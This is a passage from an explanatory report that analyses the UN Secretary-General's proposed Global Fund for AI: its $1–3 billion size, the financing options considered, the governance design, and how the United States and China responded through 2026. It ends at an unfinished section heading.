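Guterres gave the range in one sentence, without a calculation or footnote. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies lists five reference papers alongside the report. The paper on strategic pathways for AI capacity-building would be the most natural place for a costing, but Guterres cites it on the choice between ways of building capacity, not for the sum.

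He also did not say how many countries the fund would help, referring only to "a cohort". The size of that group affects the calculation more than anything else. A $3 billion fund would provide $150 million each for 20 countries, but only $50 million each for 60. He called the $1 billion to $3 billion an "initial commitment", which suggests that later groups of countries would need more money.

He had little research to help him work out a better figure. *Financing the AI Triad* (Velasco, Adan and colleagues, 2026) compared nine global funds for health, climate, infrastructure and technology for lessons an AI fund could use. It found no published research that systematically examines which ways of financing AI capacity succeed or fail in low-income countries. The range was therefore probably a judgement about scale, not a total of national budgets.

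### What would one country get?

The UN counts 92 member states as vulnerable because they are least developed countries, landlocked developing countries, or small island states. An equal split of $3 billion would give each of them $32.6 million, or about $8 million a year over four years. An equal split of $1 billion would give each $10.9 million.

Guterres calculated that recent funding announcements might miss 48 of these states, even if the proposed $60 billion African fund reached every country in Africa. If the Global Fund for AI helped only those 48, each would get $62.5 million from a $3 billion fund, or $20.8 million from a $1 billion fund. Limiting help to those 48 makes sense only if the African fund raises its money.

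The 92 also include some countries that would not need help. Singapore is on the UN's list as a small island state, yet it came third in the 2023 AI ranking that the Advisory Body reproduced in its report. The number of tier 0 countries must therefore be lower than 92, but nobody appears to have published it.

A project in Rwanda shows roughly what these sums could buy. Rwanda and the Gates Foundation announced a $7.5 million pledge for an AI Scaling Hub that will work on health care, agriculture and education, according to Velasco and colleagues. A share of $32.6 million would cover four hubs of that size, while a share of $10.9 million would cover one and leave $3.4 million for everything else. The hub may cost more than the pledge, however. Rwanda had also already paid for data centres and shared digital platforms with the help of cheap government loans and technical assistance, and a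 tier 0 country would start with less infrastructure.

Even the larger shares would not pay for training a big model from scratch. The Advisory Body reported that a company in the global South spent $70 million on a single three-month training run. The company rented its processors, and the Advisory Body thought owning them would have cost many times less.

A small country would face the same choice between renting and buying. Renting cloud services takes little money at the start, but the bills are hard to predict and the service depends on a good internet connection. A country that buys its own machines controls them and the data on them, but it has to maintain them and may not have enough users to keep them busy. Low-income countries have less than 0.1 per cent of the world's capacity in data centres that rent out space, according to the World Bank, but the bank points out that countries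 can easily buy computing services from abroad and advises governments to weigh the costs and benefits of a domestic centre. Regional pools like the ones proposed in Bridgetown would probably let each country get more computing from its share.

The fund could not afford to fix poor infrastructure, which may be the biggest problem. In 2024 the Advisory Body surveyed about 70 experts on what holds lower-income countries back in using AI. They rated poor technological and communications infrastructure as the most important barrier, just ahead of access to compute. A grant of $33 million could pay for a backup power supply at an AI centre, but it could not repair a national grid or connect the countryside to the internet.

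### Is $3 billion less than one per cent of a technology company's revenue?

Guterres's comparison in New Delhi was accurate for at least three companies. By their own annual results, Amazon took in about $717 billion in 2025 and Alphabet, Google's parent company, about $403 billion, while Apple took in about $416 billion in the year to September 2025. The $3 billion target is about 0.4 per cent of Amazon's revenue and 0.7 per cent of Apple's or Alphabet's. Microsoft and Nvidia were still below $300 billion, the revenue at which the target equals 1 per cent, when he spoke, but both have very probably passed it since.

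Revenue is what a company takes in before it pays staff, suppliers and taxes, so the comparison makes the target look more affordable than a comparison with profit would. It also gives no company a reason to pay. In the 2025 financing report, Guterres proposed asking technology companies for a much smaller percentage than the one he quoted in New Delhi.

### Grants from governments and foundations

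Guterres described voluntary contributions from governments and philanthropies as the "backbone" of the fund. Recipients would not have to repay this money. Grants suit tier 0 better than the other funding sources on his list because they require neither a project that earns money nor a government that can safely borrow more.

However, he was asking for them when some large donors were cutting aid. France planned to give €660 million to the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria for 2026 to 2028, down from €1.596 billion in the previous three years, according to ONE (2026), a campaign group. The €936 million cut is close to the bottom of the range for the Global Fund for AI. ONE called it the largest cut by any donor country, so France is an extreme case. But France planned the cut even though the health fund had disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002 and had campaigners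 to defend it. A new AI fund would have neither advantage when asking the same ministries for money.

Donors also have a serious reason to hesitate. Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that AI spending can take money from health, education and basic infrastructure, where the benefits are easier to predict, and that technology usually gets cheaper for those who wait. They weigh this against the risk that countries which invest too little will fall further behind. Guterres argued for investing, calling cuts to AI investment "short-sighted". He also said countries with better access to AI would become new markets for the companies that sell it.

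### A voluntary contribution from technology platforms

Guterres proposed that a group of large technology platforms donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of "relevant technology transactions", or one to five cents on a $100 purchase. He thought that customers and shareholders would hardly notice, and that the donations would still add up to substantial sums because the digital economy is so large.

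To raise $3 billion, the platforms would have to process $6 trillion of transactions at a rate of 0.05 per cent, or $30 trillion at 0.01 per cent. Collecting the money over four years would require between $1.5 trillion and $7.5 trillion of transactions a year.

Whether that is realistic depends on which transactions count, and Guterres did not define them. If the platforms paid on their own revenue, Amazon, Apple and Alphabet together would give about $770 million a year at the higher rate and take almost four years to raise $3 billion. At the lower rate, they would give about $154 million a year and take more than 19 years.

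The total value of sales on a platform is much larger than the platform's revenue, because most of the money goes to the sellers. Payment companies handle even larger sums. Including them would make the target easier to reach, but the contribution would no longer be tiny for the companies paying it. For example, if a payment network handled $10 trillion a year and kept $30 billion of that in fees, a contribution of 0.05 per cent would cost it $5 billion, a sixth of its revenue. The company would probably try to pass the cost on to shops.

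Guterres suggested a similar contribution from cryptocurrency exchanges and other blockchain services, partly because many of them also use a lot of computing power. He gave no rate and no estimate of what it would raise. If an exchange charged 0.1 per cent on each trade, a contribution of 0.05 per cent of the trade's value would take half its fee. The income would rise and fall with the crypto market, so it would be a poor way to fund a national AI centre, which has to pay its staff every month. He wanted safeguards for managing such money and keeping it transparent, so he evidently saw risks in accepting it.

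### Would a voluntary version of Unitaid's charge work?

The 2025 financing report cites two models for the platform contribution, both of which generally require companies or customers to pay. One is the universal service fund, which governments use to extend telephone and internet networks to places operators would otherwise neglect. The other is the airline ticket charge for Unitaid, an organisation that widens access to treatment for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. According to the United Nations, the charge has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006, or roughly $130 million a year. At that rate, the Global Fund for AI would need about 23 years to reach $3 billion.

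Governments, not Unitaid, impose the charge. In 2013 every passenger flying out of France paid €1 in economy class or €40 in business class, and these payments provided about 70 per cent of Unitaid's funding, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *Air ticket tax in France helps fight HIV/AIDS, TB and malaria* (2013). The Leading Group (2023), which promotes new ways of financing development, reported that the charge had no observed effect on French air traffic. This supports Guterres's view that people barely notice a small charge, although passengers could not opt out of this one.

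Unitaid's supporters also tried a voluntary version. MassiveGood, launched in March 2010, invited people booking travel to add a small donation for Unitaid. According to UNAIDS, the UN's HIV programme, then UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon made the first donation, of $2, at the launch. The organisers said in an interview published by the Carnegie Council that they expected it to raise hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

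A campaign to collect donations for health projects from airline travelers raised less than $300,000. The foundation behind it had spent nearly $20 million over four years, according to a summary of a Financial Times story in KFF's *Campaign To Elicit Donations For Health Projects From Airline Travelers Winds Down*. The directors said they had relied on projections by the consulting firm McKinsey that it could raise up to $1 billion a year by 2011.

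The technology worked, and all three big travel booking systems supported the scheme, but hardly anyone donated. At high-street travel agencies, about one in 100 customers gave, and the average gift was $4, according to PhocusWire's *MassiveGood charity project axed*. That comes to four cents per customer, compared with at least €1 per passenger under the French charge. Adding the Red Cross name raised the share of donors to about three in 100, and online agencies did better, but the scheme still failed.

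MassiveGood is an imperfect test of Guterres's idea because it had to persuade millions of travellers, each of whom could ignore the request, while he would need to persuade perhaps a dozen company boards. One large company could give more in a single donation than MassiveGood ever raised. Companies might also value the publicity and the chance to win customers in new markets.

But a board, unlike a traveller, has a competitive reason to refuse. If one platform contributes and its rival does not, only the first pays, but both can sell to the new users. A tax avoids this problem because all the competitors pay it. A company could also stop contributing after a bad year, while an AI centre would still have to pay salaries and electricity bills. Companies might make some large one-off gifts, but voluntary contributions are unlikely to give the fund the steady income that Unitaid received from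 the ticket charge.

Unitaid's arrangement suggests a compromise, since governments choose whether to impose its ticket levy, which passengers must then pay. Brazil pays Unitaid from its general budget but bases the amount on what a ticket levy would have raised, and Norway gives part of the revenue from a carbon tax, according to the Leading Group. A government could similarly choose to tax digital transactions and donate the proceeds to the Global Fund for AI. For the UN, this would still be voluntary financing, but Guterres specified that he wanted donations from the platforms, not a tax.

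A tax would not guarantee the money forever either. By June 2025, France's ticket tax was paying for other things, although Friends of the Global Fund Europe (2025), an advocacy group, was still praising the country's solidarity taxes as a stable source of income, protected from short-term budget pressure. According to the French Ministry for Ecological Transition, the ticket tax now raises about €1.3 billion a year, of which 80 per cent goes to the general budget and 20 per cent to transport infrastructure. At that rate, it could raise the whole $3 billion in about two years. France can still support Unitaid from its general budget, but the contribution then has to compete with other government spending.

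### Loans from development banks

Guterres suggested that the fund could share the cost of projects with multilateral development banks such as the World Bank. For example, the fund might give a country $10 million for training and a national strategy while a bank lent it $20 million for a data centre. The country would have a $30 million project but owe the bank $20 million plus interest. On the same terms, $1 billion in grants could support $3 billion of work, and developing countries would eventually pay for two-thirds of it.

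This is one of the more practical ideas because the banks already do similar work. They have financed broadband, data centres and digital identity systems in low- and middle-income countries over the past decade, according to NextBillion's *Financing AI Transformation in LMICs*. Rwanda borrowed from the World Bank and the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank for its digital infrastructure.

Co-financing is less suitable for the countries that the fund is supposed to help first. Guterres wrote that development finance becomes more viable as countries move up the tiers. Co-financing would probably help most in tiers 1 and 2, where a new data centre would have users and perhaps some income. He also thought that joint public and private investment in local AI companies would work only after a country had reached the minimum capacity.

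### AI development bonds

A bond would let the fund spend future donations immediately. Guterres took the idea from the International Finance Facility for Immunisation, which issues "vaccine bonds" for Gavi, the international vaccine alliance. Donor governments sign legally binding promises to pay over 10 to 20 years. The World Bank, which manages the money, turns those promises into bonds and sells them to investors. Gavi gets the proceeds straight away, and the donors' later payments go to the bondholders. The United Nations University (2026) calls this "aid securitization".

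The vaccine bonds nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years, according to the 2025 financing report. They did this by making donors' future payments available early, and donors still had to pay the full amount. If the Global Fund for AI borrowed $3 billion at 4 per cent interest over 15 years, donors would have to pay about $270 million a year, or just over $4 billion in total, before fees.

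Investors would lend only against signed promises from governments they trusted, so a bond could not replace government grants. The Global Fund for AI had no known commitments to borrow against. A bond could still help if a few finance ministries were willing to promise $20 million or $30 million a year but could not provide several hundred million at once.

This kind of borrowing also suits vaccines better than computers. Early vaccination can protect a child for many years, so it makes sense for donors to pay for it over a long period. Computing equipment ages quickly, as the Advisory Body warned. Guterres wanted AI bonds to have an even longer horizon than vaccine bonds and thought they would particularly suit data centres, so donors could still be paying for processors long after the recipient country had replaced them. Borrowing makes more sense for buildings, power connections and the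 training of university teachers, which stay useful for longer.

### Debt-for-AI swaps

Guterres proposed debt swaps for AI, in which a creditor cancels or reduces part of what a country owes and the country agrees to spend an equivalent sum on AI at home. A country that owed another government $50 million might spend the money on computing equipment and training instead of repaying it. The creditor could make the relief depend on milestones, such as adopting a national strategy or training a certain number of specialists. The money would come from the debtor's own budget and would not have to pass through the Global Fund for AI.

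Masha and Duran (2026) point out in *From Galápagos to the Gulf of Guinea*, a study of four countries, that recent debt swaps have paid for particular projects, unlike the broad debt relief programmes of earlier decades. An AI centre could be one such project. The sums can also be large compared with what the fund would offer each country. A swap by Côte d'Ivoire made about €330 million available over five years for more than 30 new schools, according to GlobalCapital's *Nine countries in pipeline for debt-for-development swaps*. That is more than ten times what each country would get if $3 billion were split equally among 92 countries. Barbados refinanced $300 million with guarantees from two development banks and saved over $125 million for water treatment and irrigation, according to Context's *Debt-for-climate swaps*.

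Other deals have been much smaller. The Seychelles restructured only $22 million, less than 3 per cent of its debt, according to the consulting firm Dalberg, which also found that high legal and financial costs limit the use of swaps. Columbia SIPA's *Debt Swaps, Multilateralism, and Search for Innovative Financing Solutions* recommends simpler agreements between two governments, like Egypt's, for countries with little administrative capacity. Most tier 0 countries would fall into that group.

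A swap also helps only a country that has debts its creditors are willing to reduce. The World Bank advises governments considering a swap to look at what else they and their donors could do with the same resources. For a country with too few schools or clinics, a debt-for-AI swap might well be a worse deal than the debt-for-education swap Côte d'Ivoire made.

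## How did the UN propose to structure and run the fund?

In his 2025 financing report, Guterres proposed a pooled fund in which a steering committee of donors, UN bodies and representatives of the recipients would choose projects with advice from independent experts. The fund would pay out ordinary grants or instalments that depended on results, and it would close after meeting its goals. He also described a platform where funders could coordinate their plans and a service for matching donated training or computing time with countries that needed it. He did not settle who would host the fund, how the committee would vote or what a country would have to do to qualify, and no fuller plan from 2026 has turned up.

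### Who would make the decisions?

In the UN's 2025 financing report, Guterres modeled the proposed fund on the UN's multi-partner trust funds, with an administrative agent to hold the money and a steering committee to decide how to spend it. A small government would then go through one application process instead of a different one for each donor.

The committee would include donors, relevant UN bodies and other stakeholders, among them "representatives of beneficiaries". That phrase could mean finance ministers from recipient countries or the nurses and farmers who would use the AI systems. Guterres did not say how many seats each group would get, so his description would allow either a large donor majority or equal numbers of donors and recipients.

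Independent technical panels would assess the projects, covering both matters specific to a sector, such as health or farming, and questions common to all sectors, such as whether the equipment suits the task. Guterres wrote that investment decisions would be "subject to" these panels, which leaves it unclear whether they could block a project or only advise against it.

Smaller donors and civil society organisations would give their views through an advisory group. UN pooled funds often keep committee seats for their larger donors, so a government that gave $500,000 might well be in the advisory group and have no vote.

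Guterres wanted the fund to make its contributions and decisions public and to publish a yearly report on its results. Independent evaluators would follow the projects while they were running. But he said that financial reporting would be "in the aggregate, indicating overall spending by the Fund". The public might therefore learn that a country had won a grant, but not how much of it went on processors or consultants.

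The fund would also have a limited life, with benchmarks and an exit strategy for when it had met its goals. This might appeal to donors who don't want to pay for another permanent institution. Guterres did not say what would happen if the goals were still unmet after the two to four years he had in mind. Even a successful project would leave an AI centre that had to keep paying for salaries and cloud computing. He expected countries to find it easier to get development finance by then, but banks are usually more willing to lend for construction than for salaries.

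### An imagined application

No country has been able to apply to the fund, so this example is invented. It follows Guterres's design where he gave one, and the other details are guesses.

A landlocked tier 0 country of ten million people has no AI strategy and only a handful of specialists. Its health ministry wants software in the two main local languages that helps nurses in rural clinics recognise dangerous pregnancies. The ministry forms a committee with the national university, the nurses' association, a patients' group and a telephone company. The committee applies for $20 million over three years: $8 million for training, $5 million for computing, $4 million for health data and language recordings, and $3 million for a national strategy and a small AI centre.

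A technical panel reads the application. Its computing expert notices that the ministry plans to put its processors in a building that loses power most afternoons. She recommends renting cloud services and buying one small machine with a battery, which brings the total down to $18 million. An expert in maternal health wants the ministry to try the software in a few clinics first. In the advisory group, a privacy organisation asks who will be able to see the patients' records, and the ministry agrees to remove names before anyone uses the records to adapt a model.

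The steering committee approves the project and publishes its decision. The agent then pays out the first $6 million. In a typical UN pooled fund, the money would go to a UN body such as the UN Development Programme (UNDP), which would buy the equipment and hire the trainers. Guterres did not say whether the ministry could receive it directly.

The other $12 million depends on results. The agent will pay $5 million after the government has adopted a strategy and 150 people have passed an exam, and $7 million after an evaluator has found that nurses in the trial clinics use the software and miss fewer dangerous cases. A year later, the strategy is ready but only 90 people have passed. The committee can withhold the $5 million from a country that plainly needs it, or it can pay anyway and show future applicants that the targets are negotiable.

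### Grants and payment on results

Guterres offered two ways for the fund to pay, ordinary grants and payment on results. For an ordinary grant, the applicant sets out its goals, activities and budget, and the fund pays on that basis. He thought this would let tier 0 countries plan ahead, since they have few other sources of money. Payment on results ties some or all of the money to outcomes that the fund and the country agree in advance. Guterres expected it to make recipients more accountable and to reward them for what they achieved, not just for their activities.

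Guterres took the second method from the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. In countries that receive its grants, a committee called a country coordinating mechanism brings together national stakeholders, who design and carry out the programmes. Independent experts review their proposals, and later payments depend on whether the programme has met its targets and used the money properly. Guterres suggested that an AI fund could use the same system, with AI experts on the review panel and milestones for AI capacity.

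He also suggested copying the AIDS fund's multi-stakeholder board, with "balanced representation". This is not fully consistent with the steering committee he described earlier in the same report, where he said nothing about balance. The difference could matter a great deal to recipients, because donors to the AIDS fund cannot pass a decision alone. Under its by-laws, ten of the 20 voting board members come from donors and ten from recipient countries and civil society, and a decision that goes to a vote needs two-thirds of each group.

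Guterres praised the AIDS fund's independent Office of the Inspector General, which investigates misuse of money, but did not propose one for the AI fund. UN bodies' own auditors would check any money that passed through those bodies. If the fund paid ministries directly, it would need another arrangement.

Measuring the results may be the hardest part, because "AI capacity" has no unit as obvious as the number of people a health programme treats. Guterres thought payment on results would particularly suit developing national AI strategies and building institutions. But a government can pay a consultant to write a strategy, collect the money and then ignore the document. Guterres himself noted that many countries with a strategy did not yet have a clear plan for carrying it out.

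In November 2026, a brief on capacity-building by the UN's scientific panel on AI gave another reason for caution about payment on results. The panel found that figures for compute, models and training "tell only part of the story", according to the UN Innovation Network's summary, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. Judging by that summary, the brief was not about payment on results, but a fund could most easily tie its payments to these figures. A country could install the promised processors and train the promised number of people without making anyone better off.

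Guterres wrote in his report that over 87 per cent of graduates from a German training programme for officials had "implemented national AI strategies within 18 months", and he took this as proof that the training worked. He gave no source. Such a figure can easily mislead, because an official rarely implements a national strategy alone, and five graduates from the same country could all count the same strategy. Some of those governments might have adopted one without the course.

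Results-based payments are also hard for poor countries, which have the fewest statistics for measuring progress and cannot easily spend money first and wait for the fund to repay them. The sensible approach would be to start with an ordinary grant, use part of it to record where the country stands, and tie only later payments to results. Guterres's design allows this, though he did not say how the fund should combine ordinary grants with results-based payments.

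The panel's brief also suggests a better measure. UNIN reported that countries can work with native speakers to build test sets that show how well an AI system performs in a local language. A fund could pay for the test set and later reward real improvement on it. It would need to keep some questions secret, or developers could tune a system to pass the test.

### A platform for funders

Guterres expected plenty of AI funding to bypass the fund, whatever its size, so he proposed a coordination platform for governments, foundations, development banks and other funders. The platform would not finance projects, and each funder would keep making its own decisions. Countries in every tier could benefit, including those too advanced to receive grants from the fund.

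Large donors would meet every quarter to share their upcoming plans. For example, if a development bank planned a data centre in a country where a foundation was training engineers, they could arrange for the first engineers to graduate around the time the centre opened. The platform could also write a charter on how funders should divide the work, keep a list of projects ready for investment, and help funders measure results in the same way. It might publish a yearly report on the state of AI capacity-building and advise on whether a proposed project was likely to work.

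Guterres wanted to avoid the fragmentation that had developed among green and climate funds. He said there was evidence that coordination platforms had been useful in climate and health, but he cited none. The idea is still reasonable, because a platform needs only a small staff and would be worth having even if the fund raised very little. Its weakness is that it could not make donors change their plans. Two donors could discover at a quarterly meeting that they were planning the same training course and both go ahead, perhaps because each had already announced it at home.

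### Matching donated services with countries

The second companion proposal was a matching service for in-kind contributions. A country would ask for something it lacked, such as cloud credits, training courses or data sets, and the service would look for a company, university or government that could provide it. As one example of useful non-financial help, Guterres cited Possible, an organisation in Nepal that trained community health workers in AI-assisted diagnosis and set up telehealth hubs with donated equipment.

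Guterres suggested that companies could charge for some of the help, at cost or at least below their usual rate, and gain new customers and skilled workers in return. A country that bought discounted cloud services, for example, would save money while its engineers learned to use the company's tools. When the discount ended, the country might have to pay full price or spend a lot of time and money moving to another provider. A good matching service would require companies to let countries take their data and models elsewhere, but Guterres did not include this condition.

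He said the help should fit the receiving country's national AI strategy, but most tier 0 countries don't have one. The service would have to either make exceptions for them or require them to write a strategy first.

The shared pools of processors that Xinhua reported from the Bridgetown summit in November 2026 would meet a similar need. A company can end its cloud credits when its priorities change, whereas countries that jointly owned a regional computer could rely on it for as long as it lasted. They would have to agree on who could use it and who paid for the electricity.

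The network of national centres could do part of this work. In his 2025 report, Guterres invited member states to create such centres and said that a UN-supported network could help make in-kind contributions available. He did not explain how the network and the matching service would divide the work.

### How the design changed after 2024

In September 2024, the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence had proposed a looser arrangement that would combine cash and donated services in one fund.

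| | Advisory Body, 2024 | Guterres, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Board members from governments, companies, philanthropy, civil society and UN agencies | Steering committee of donors, UN bodies and others, including beneficiaries' representatives |
| Expert advice | For example, through the UN's scientific panel on AI | Independent technical panels |
| In-kind help | Part of the fund | Separate matching service |
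| Route for the money | Partly through a network of capacity-building centres | Grants for projects under national ownership |
| Lifetime | No limit given | Limited, with an exit strategy |
| Models | CERN, Gavi, the AIDS fund, a fund for crisis data and commercial time-sharing services | Multi-partner trust funds and the AIDS fund |

Judging by their models, the two proposals had rather different purposes. CERN is a European laboratory where many countries share particle physics equipment that none of them would build alone. The Advisory Body wanted something similar for AI and suggested that developers could pay "reasonable usage fees" for time on shared computers. These fees would have helped cover maintenance and running costs, the same costs that could cause trouble when Guterres's fund closed. Guterres was more interested in giving each country a basic capacity of its own.

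Separating cash from donated services would let the matching service start work without waiting for $3 billion. But the Advisory Body had combined them so that countries would get compute, skills and data together. Under the 2025 design, a country might instead receive a grant from the fund, cloud credits from a company and training from a foreign university, all at different times. The coordination platform could help, but only if everyone involved took part.

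The Advisory Body also proposed a faster timetable. It wanted a new AI office in the UN Secretariat to work out the fund's governance and ask governments, companies and civil society for comments, "with a view to funding initial projects within six months of establishment". A year later, at the launch of the Global Dialogue on 25 September 2025, Guterres said he would "soon begin consultations with Member States, potential funders and partners" on establishing the fund (*Secretary-General's remarks at High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting*).

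Those talks may have changed the design, but only the missing 2026 recommendations would show how. *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a UN News story of 23 November on allAfrica about the Bridgetown summit, still described the fund as something the Secretary-General "has proposed", and presented it as a way to narrow the gap between countries' abilities to manage the risks of AI. This is closer to the 2024 plan, in which the fund would have paid for safety testing tools, than to the 2025 design, which emphasised basic national capacity. But one sentence in a news story is weak evidence that the plan changed.

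### What Guterres left undecided

An options paper does not have to answer every question, but a finance ministry would want to know most of the following before it promised a large sum:

- **Host.** Guterres mentioned only "a relevant administrative agent". The UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office would be the obvious choice. But he also saw a possible role for development banks in governing and operating the fund, so a bank could end up holding the money.
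- **Voting.** He did not say whether the committee would decide by consensus or by majority, or whether larger donors would have more votes.
- **Eligibility.** He did not say who would assign countries to tiers. A government just above the line would have good reason to argue.
- **Recipients.** The money might go to ministries, universities and local companies, or only to UN bodies that work with them.
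- **Conditions.** He wanted projects to respect national ownership and follow evidence. He did not say whether the fund could refuse a government that planned to use its new capacity for surveillance.
- **Methods of payment.** He did not divide the money between ordinary grants and payment on results.

How to divide votes could well be the most difficult question. Donors often expect influence in proportion to their money, while recipients have a strong case for an equal say over projects in their own countries. Guterres could put off that argument in 2025 because nobody had yet offered any money.

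### Would it duplicate existing UN funds?

Guterres warned that the growing number of AI funding announcements could lead to duplicated administration and expertise, and to competition among funds.

During negotiations in 2025 on resolution 80/173, some governments raised similar concerns about other AI schemes. They objected that a fellowship for government officials and a survey of the UN's AI training might duplicate existing work, according to CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document*, which did not name the governments. Both proposals stayed in the final text. The objections did not concern the fund, but the same governments would probably have been at least as wary of a new body seeking $3 billion.

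Even supporters of the fund wanted it to build on existing UN arrangements. In a submission to the Global Dialogue, CCG and GNI (2026) asked governments to take the proposal forward. CCG, the Centre for Communication Governance, is a research centre in Delhi, and GNI, the Global Network Initiative, includes technology companies and human rights groups among its members. They suggested that the fund learn from UNDP, which combines its core budget with pooled funds and payments from governments and others. They also wanted the fund to use the UN bodies already working in each country and region.

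The Advisory Body answered the charge of duplication by arguing that no existing global fund had both the scale and the mandate to do the job, according to Guterres's summary in the United Nations' financing report. It thought that funds such as the UN's Joint Sustainable Development Goals Fund, which has a section for digital projects, struggled to raise money from companies, had limited expertise in AI and did not always pay governments or other organisations outside the UN.

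The last point has some support from the Digital Cooperation Fund, the small UN fund for digital policy. Its steering committee recently created a way for outside organisations to join its projects, but they must bring their own money, receive none from the participating UN bodies, and have no part in the decisions. A university in a tier 0 country could hardly build a computing centre on those terms.

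But a new fund would not necessarily be different. Guterres based his design on the same kind of trust fund and did not promise to pay ministries or universities directly. Raising money from companies would also be hard for a new fund. The UN could gain expertise by hiring AI specialists for an existing fund, which would be quicker and cheaper than starting another one.

The proposed scale is a better argument for a separate fund. A $3 billion programme would overwhelm a small section of a general development fund, and a separate fund would be easier to evaluate and close. If donors offered only $50 million, however, the money would be better placed in a fund that already had staff, rules and a bank account.

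### How much would it cost to run?

The Advisory Body noted in 2024 that member states had little appetite for "an expensive new organization". It was discussing an international AI agency with enforcement powers, but governments that are cutting aid are unlikely to be more generous towards a fund. Guterres replied that pooling would reduce overheads because donors would share one administration.

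Even with a shared administration, the UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office would charge a one per cent fee, or $30 million on $3 billion. Under the UN's standard agreements, the UN bodies that carry out projects normally add 7 per cent for their indirect costs, or about $194 million if all the money went through them. The two charges would total about $224 million, almost seven times each country's share if 92 countries split the $3 billion equally. A UN body that hired a contractor would also have to cover the contractor's overheads.

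The fee could still be good value for a small donor. A government giving $5 million would struggle to find good projects, check the accounts and evaluate the results in a dozen countries for the roughly $400,000 the UN would charge. A large donor that already has staff in those countries might do better on its own.

### Could company donors steer the money?

Companies could gain influence over the fund if large donors got seats on the steering committee, if their former employees sat on the technical panels, or if their discounted services determined which technology a country adopted. The Tech Policy Press commentary had already warned that donors may have a stake in how the UN spends their money.

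CCG and GNI made a related complaint that powerful states, influential technology companies and a select group of organisations from richer countries dominated discussions of AI governance in general. Civil society groups from developing countries took part, they said, but often without any real say in the agenda or the outcome. These groups could easily have just as little say through an advisory group without a vote.

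As safeguards, Guterres wanted the advisory group to work "without undue preponderance of commercial interests" and the fund to publish its contributions and decisions. But the first safeguard would not cover the steering committee, which would control the money. He did not exclude company donors from that committee or require its members to declare their interests.

He also had reason to include companies because he hoped for their money and thought they understood what the market needed. A rule on conflicts of interest would be a reasonable compromise. If a cloud company gave $100 million and a country then applied for a grant to rent that company's servers, the company's representative could leave the room while the others decided. The country should also have to compare prices from other providers before signing a contract.

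## How did governments respond to the proposal?

Searches up to early December 2026 found no government that had publicly endorsed or rejected the Global Fund for AI by name. Governments talked about AI a great deal at the UN that year, mostly about who should control it. The United States rejected "global governance" of AI, while many developing countries wanted a bigger say in the rules. A November summit in Barbados came closest to the fund's purpose when it called for more investment in AI capacity. Some government may have backed the fund in an unreported speech, since delegations made 194 statements in the General Assembly's September debate alone.

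### The United States

Michael Kratsios, President Donald Trump's science and technology adviser, led the US delegation in New Delhi. On 20 February, the day after Guterres called for the fund, Kratsios said that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI, according to the AFP story *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (Space Daily, 2026). He argued that AI could not lead to a better future under "bureaucracies and centralised control".

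He instead offered what he called "real AI sovereignty", meaning that countries should build their own AI systems on American technology, as New India Abroad's *US rejects global AI governance pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026) reports. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes the policy behind this offer in *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. The Trump administration believed that many international efforts favoured "burdensome regulations" and were open to Chinese influence. It wanted American technology to spread so widely that American standards would spread with it.

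The US administration had also voted against appointing the 40 members of the UN's scientific panel on AI. The General Assembly approved the appointments on 12 February by 117 votes to two.

Trump repeated the main objection in his speech to the General Assembly on 22 September. He said the United States rejected every attempt to set up a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to a Xinhua story in Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he added. The next day, Kratsios told the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", the Center on International Cooperation reported.

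Both men were talking about control of AI, and no US statement on the fund itself was found. Their objection doesn't strictly apply to the fund. If it trained engineers and rented computing time, it would set no rules for American companies and might well buy from them. But a UN committee could spend the money on Chinese equipment or attach conditions that the administration disliked.

Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, left a little more room for cooperation. In June, he said that the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026), but he was open to working with other countries on some technology and cybersecurity issues. The talks he mentioned were with allies about threats to national security rather than funding for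 computing centres in poor countries.

The United States therefore looks very unlikely to contribute to the fund while Trump is president. But it could not stop other governments from contributing, because contributions are voluntary and it has no veto in the General Assembly, as the vote on the panel showed.

### China and the World AI Cooperation Organization

China's public position was much closer to the fund's aims. At the Security Council meeting in September, its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for international solidarity and equal attention to development and safety, according to 尚 and 谭's Chinese-language Xinhua report, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026). But China put its main diplomatic effort into an organisation of its own.

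Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 16 July, according to China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026). The independent intergovernmental organisation will be based in Shanghai. It aims to promote international cooperation on AI and its governance, and to steer the technology in a "beneficial, safe and equitable direction". China's Foreign Ministry had earlier said the proposal reflected the wishes of the global South and would help bridge the AI divide.

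China Daily names China as a signatory but not the other 28 countries, and the searches found no full list. Governments often have to ratify such an agreement after signing it, so it may start with fewer than 29 members. The searches found no budget and no sum set aside for developing countries. The agreement mentions "joint contribution", but this is part of a standard Chinese diplomatic phrase about shared decisions and benefits and doesn't commit anyone to pay.

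The organisation could complement the fund. Under the agreement, the organisation will follow the purposes of the UN Charter, and Guterres was in Shanghai for the signing. China had also joined the UN's network of national centres for AI capacity-building. If the organisation mainly ran training courses and wrote common standards, a country could take part in that work and also ask the Global Fund for AI to pay for its computers.

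China's own organisation in Shanghai would be more of a rival to the fund in raising money. A government with $50 million to spend on AI abroad usually wants some influence over the result and some credit for it. China would get more of both from the Shanghai organisation than from one seat among many on a UN steering committee. Guterres asked for support for the fund in Shanghai the day after the ceremony, but China did not follow with a pledge. Like other governments, China may still be waiting for his recommendations, though it started its own organisation without waiting for them.

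### Did the New Delhi declaration back the fund?

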